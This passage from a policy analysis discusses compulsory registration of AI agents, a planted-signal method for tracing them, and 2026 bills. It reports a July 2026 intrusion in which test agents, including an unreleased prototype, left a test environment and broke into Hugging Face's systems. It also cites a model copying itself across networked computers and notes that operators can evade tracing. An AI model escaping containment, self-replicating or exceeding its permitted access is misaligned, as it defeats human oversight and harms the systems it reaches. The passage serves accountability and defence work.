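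Self-hosted agents leave no such records. They run on computers the operator controls, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A hospital might self-host an agent to keep patients' records in the building, and it would probably register the agent if the law required it. A fraudster who self-hosts is much harder to find. In the extreme case, an agent may have no operator to register it because a model copied itself without anyone deploying the copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a simplified test by Anthropic's researchers in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers of a network in four of five trials.

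A country's registration law may not cover an agent run from abroad. The country can extend the law to foreign companies that serve its residents, but it will struggle to enforce it against a company with no staff, money or business partners there.

By definition, a register of deployed agents leaves out internal test agents, which developers run to find out what a model can do.

| Agent | Would a legal duty get it registered? | Another way to trace it |
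|---|---|---|
| Careless deployer's | Often, if the deployer finds it | The model provider's account records |
| Malicious operator's | Rarely | The model provider's account records |
| Self-hosted | Only if the operator is honest | The hosting company, payments, seized computers |
| Run from abroad | If the operator does business in the country | The provider, or a foreign authority |
| Internal test | Only if the duty covers tests | The developer's own logs |

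One agent can belong in several rows. A fraudster abroad who self-hosts is beyond most of the methods in the last column.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows that a test agent can be hard to trace even when the victim has detailed records.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
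| 20 | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 28 | OpenAI adds that one of the models was a prototype it never meant to release |

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still didn't know which model the agents ran on, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. It reported the intrusion to the police.

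The agents that broke into Hugging Face were traced to OpenAI almost by accident. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the effects of the attack, apparently without suspecting its own models. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) then announced that the agents were its own and had left a test environment. The announcement came about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

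Hugging Face would have learned almost nothing from a register of deployed agents. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the prototype was the main driver. The prototype had no deployer, customers or product name. An entry for GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't have helped much either, because OpenAI was testing the model with weakened safeguards, which no customer's entry would have described. Chocron and colleagues point out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI.

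The register could also cover tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would make one entry per test, giving the dates, the kind of ability and a contact available at any hour. The prototype's name could stay in the restricted part. One entry would be enough even for a test as large as this one, in which about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Davis Wright Tremaine describes. With these entries, an authority could have searched for tests of hacking ability running on 11 July and phoned the developers, probably only a handful of companies.

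Such a call might not have produced an immediate answer, since OpenAI didn't yet know on 16 July that its agents were responsible. But a question about a particular weekend would have given its staff a reason to check their test logs. Without the entry, Hugging Face had to wait until OpenAI worked this out and came forward.

*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. California knew whom to sue because OpenAI had identified itself, which a less forthcoming developer might not have done.

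### Planting a signal for the model provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that needs no register. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. The model provider then looks for that signal in its logs. They call the signal a canary, and the method has four steps:

1. The authority puts the signal into something the agent is about to read, such as a reply to one of its emails.
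2. It notes when the agent read the signal, then sends the signal and a short time window to the model providers.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. If a provider finds matches, it ranks them and looks up the accounts. It can then warn the account holder, suspend the account or, with proper legal authority, pass on the details.

The search takes place inside the provider's systems, so the authority doesn't read other customers' conversations. The search also needs logs from only a short period, so the 30-day retention limits at OpenAI and Anthropic are much less of a problem.

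If an operator isn't trying to hide, the signal can be a random reference code. In the experiments, the search found every code that Chocron and colleagues put into a conversation. Ordinary software can still lose a code, for example when a voice agent mishears it or a browsing agent summarises the page.

The authority could try this on the unregistered refund agent by posing as a customer and asking for a refund under a booking reference that exists nowhere else. The provider should find the reference in the contractor's account, and the contractor could name the travel company. This would fail if the company had already switched the agent off. If the agent was still running on 28 April, the method would show which account it was using that day, but not how it was configured on 14 March.

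#### Five signals at once

A malicious operator may remove anything that looks like a code, so Chocron and colleagues also use signals in the meaning or style of a text, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the layout of a web page. Each signal is common, so finding one proves little. The authority secretly picks several from a longer list (30 signals for conversations), and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them.

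Their main results use five signals:

| Setting | Signals needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |

The high detection rates come from laboratory tests in which a language model wrote the conversations. The false-match rate for cyber tasks is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the signals easier to detect.

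Even a low rate of false matches would make the right session hard to identify. Suppose 100,000 conversations are in progress with a provider when the agent reads the signals. A rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 false matches and at most one correct match. The rate for web pages would produce 10,600 false matches.

The provider can apply a stricter test that requires six of nine signals, which lowers the false-match rate in conversations to 0.20%. That still leaves 200 wrong matches among 100,000 conversations, and the search finds only 79% of the marked sessions.

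Repeating the search might work better. If the authority planted five fresh signals and the two results were independent, about 23 of the 1,500 wrong matches would match again, and fewer than one would remain after a third round, on average. The right session would match in all three rounds about 90% of the time. In practice the results wouldn't be fully independent, because writing that happens to resemble one set of signals may well resemble another. An account with thousands of sessions would also have many more chances to match by accident.

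The method is therefore useful for narrowing a search, but a match is weak proof. Chocron and colleagues recommend that providers review matches before acting on them and choose a threshold that suits the consequences of a mistake. This evidence is enough to justify sending 20 account holders a question, but not to justify suspending 1,500 accounts.

Operators can also sharply reduce recovery by evading the method, especially if they know how it works, though evasion tends to make the agent worse at its task. The method cannot trace agents on self-hosted models, because no provider receives the text. The authority must also be able to reach the agent or guess what it will read next. If it puts the signal in the wrong place, the trace fails without implicating anyone.

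Internal test agents fall somewhere in between. OpenAI had logs of its own test, so in principle it could have searched them for a code that Hugging Face had planted. Hugging Face would have had to plant the code in the two days between detecting the attack and ending it. OpenAI would have had to search its research systems as well as its customers' accounts, which a law could require.

### The argument for compulsory registration

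Planted signals can't replace a register, because they don't record who deployed an agent or how it was configured. But a register in which only the willing appear has obvious gaps. The argument for making registration compulsory has four premises:

1. Victims often can't identify the deployer of the agent that harmed them.
2. A legal duty would bring enough agents into the register to matter.
3. Investigators could get from an agent's action to its entry.
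4. The benefit would exceed the burden.

#### Victims often can't identify the deployer

The travel company's customers could find the agent's deployer, and police can trace individual cases by going from one company to the next. If investigators can already find the deployer, a register only saves them some time.

But the number of cases may grow faster than the number of investigators. Chocron and colleagues compare tracing with the cataloguing of software weaknesses, reports of which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards institute NIST processed 45% more reports in 2025 than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. They also cite a Gartner forecast that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The forecast covers applications rather than harm, but saving time on each case would be valuable if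 cases multiplied. Even Hugging Face, a technically expert victim, could not identify the operator at all. The premise seems sound for messages with no name or a false one, but weaker for those from ordinary businesses that sign their emails.

#### A duty would cover enough agents

The most doubtful premise is that the agents involved in incidents will be registered. The people most likely to do serious harm are the least likely to register their agents, and those who run the Dutch and UK registers have struggled to get complete entries even from public bodies.

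*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a register doesn't have to persuade criminals to sign up if other people refuse to deal with unregistered agents. An agent usually needs computing power, payments or data from somebody, so each bank or platform that turns unregistered agents away leaves them fewer places to get what they need. The paper also argues for introducing the duty to register early, because otherwise it has to be extended to all the agents already in use.

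The answer works for payments but less well for email, where the provider can't easily tell an agent from a person. A criminal can also use a stolen account or a registered company's agent. The share of incidents that the register covers therefore depends largely on who causes them. Suppose 80% of honest deployers register and no malicious operators do. The register then covers 56% of incidents if honest deployers cause 70% of them, but only 24% if they cause 30%. There seem to be no reliable figures for this split, which would be worth measuring before anyone promises that a register will catch scammers.

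#### Investigators could get from an action to an entry

Even an accurate register is little use for tracing if agents' actions can't be linked to its entries. Signed web requests could provide that link, but the standard for them is still a draft and doesn't cover email. An agent that operates its user's browser is even harder to identify, because its requests appear to come from the user.

A law could make the link a condition of access by requiring platforms to give agents a separate entrance and check their registration there. For agents that show no identifier, planted signals could help the provider find the account, and the account numbers in the register would then lead to the deployer. This would have worked on the refund agent if it had been registered and the contractor had used a separate account for each client. The premise can therefore be made true, but only with measures beyond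 registration.

#### The benefit exceeds the burden

At €50 an hour, the 1,500 hours of form-filling for the contractor's 6,000 deployments would cost €75,000, or €37.50 for each of the 2,000 companies. An entry that saved investigators 40 hours would save €2,000 at the same rate, so the forms would pay for themselves if one deployment in 160 ever needed tracing.

This rough calculation leaves out the cost of running the register and of the software that reports changes. It also leaves out the main benefit, which is stopping a harmful agent sooner. Nobody has good data on these yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* predicts that registration will help the economy, for instance by making liability clearer, but says the effect still has to be measured.

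Besides taking time, a duty to register would deprive private people of anonymity and might lead small developers to give up on useful projects. Governments also disagree about how much regulation the industry can bear. Sabin (2026) reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that US officials urged other G20 countries in September to take a hands-off approach to AI. Limiting the duty to agents that contact people or make payments would address much of this objection.

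With that limit, the case for requiring businesses to register their agents is fairly convincing, because businesses have an address, can afford to file the form, and will mostly obey. The case is much weaker for private hobbyists, and catching criminals depends more on banks and platforms than on the register. Developers' tests need a separate duty, because "deployer" doesn't describe a company that is only testing.

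### The bills of 2026

Several bills of 2026 would register agents, or at least make somebody list them, but none of those below would create a general duty to register every deployed agent:

| Proposal | What it would require or allow | Main gap for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, US Senate | Companies that provide consumers' agents register before using large platforms' interfaces | Leaves out most businesses' own agents |
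| Stop Rogue AI Act, US House | Standards for listing the agents on an organisation's systems | The lists stay inside the organisation |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, US | AI crawlers tell websites who they are and what they want | No central list |
| Vietnam's draft identification law | Electronic identities for software, linkable to an owner | No check on what an agent does |
| Estonia's bill | People may register a code for their software | Registration is a choice |

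The AI AGENT Act, or S. 5051, comes closest to compulsory registration. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward. The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), requires a provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents may use the interfaces of platforms with more than 50 million US customers. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so hobbyists aren't exempt.

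The draft enforces this sensibly. A platform may refuse any agent whose provider hasn't registered, the FTC can remove a provider that breaks its duties, and fines count each affected user as a separate violation. The initial check is weaker, because the FTC may let providers vouch for themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, so a dishonest provider could operate for about six months before the evaluation is finished.

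The provisions on records matter more to an investigator. Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they do for a user, and they could not pass their authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. But the user could order the agent to delete records, which protects an ordinary shopper's privacy and also lets someone who uses an agent for fraud remove the evidence. The registration clause doesn't specify what a provider must enter, so the FTC could require a model version and a configuration hash, or little more than a name.

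Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill is written for agents that connect to a platform through a separate channel, not for agents that control a user's browser. It also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The bill is pending before the Senate's commerce committee.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September, is aimed more at careless deployers. It would give NIST a year to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, checking who built and operates it, and keeping tamper-proof logs. Sabin reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though companies that bid for federal contracts would face pressure to follow them. The travel company could ignore the standards, but if it followed them, it would at least have an up-to-date list to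 give the authority and might discover agents it hadn't known about.

The other two American proposals are narrower. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require AI crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). Incident tracing could then start from a name in a website's logs, if the crawler's operator tells the truth. The AI Kill Switch Act, which isn't about registration, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow or shut down their most powerful models.

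The Kill Switch Act also contains a reporting duty, but it leaves out the same agents that a register of deployments misses. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, however, developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or a loss of control, and only if they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI could argue that July's intrusion was part of a test, although it reached another company's systems. The draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind. It would be easy to change the exemption so that it ends when an agent leaves the test environment.

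Vietnam's government presented its draft law to the National Assembly in October. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it as extending electronic identity to software, applications and digital services, each of which could be linked to its owner or lawful manager. That would help an investigator find the person behind an agent. The Estonian bill could do the same for people who choose to register. Argentina's bill covers companies run by agents, so it wouldn't list agents that ordinary companies use.

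The American bills may not pass. Sabin writes that other AI bills have made little progress in Congress this session. The Stop Rogue AI Act has sponsors from both parties and the support of several security companies, which may improve its chances. But even if it passed this month, NIST would have until December 2027 to publish the standards.
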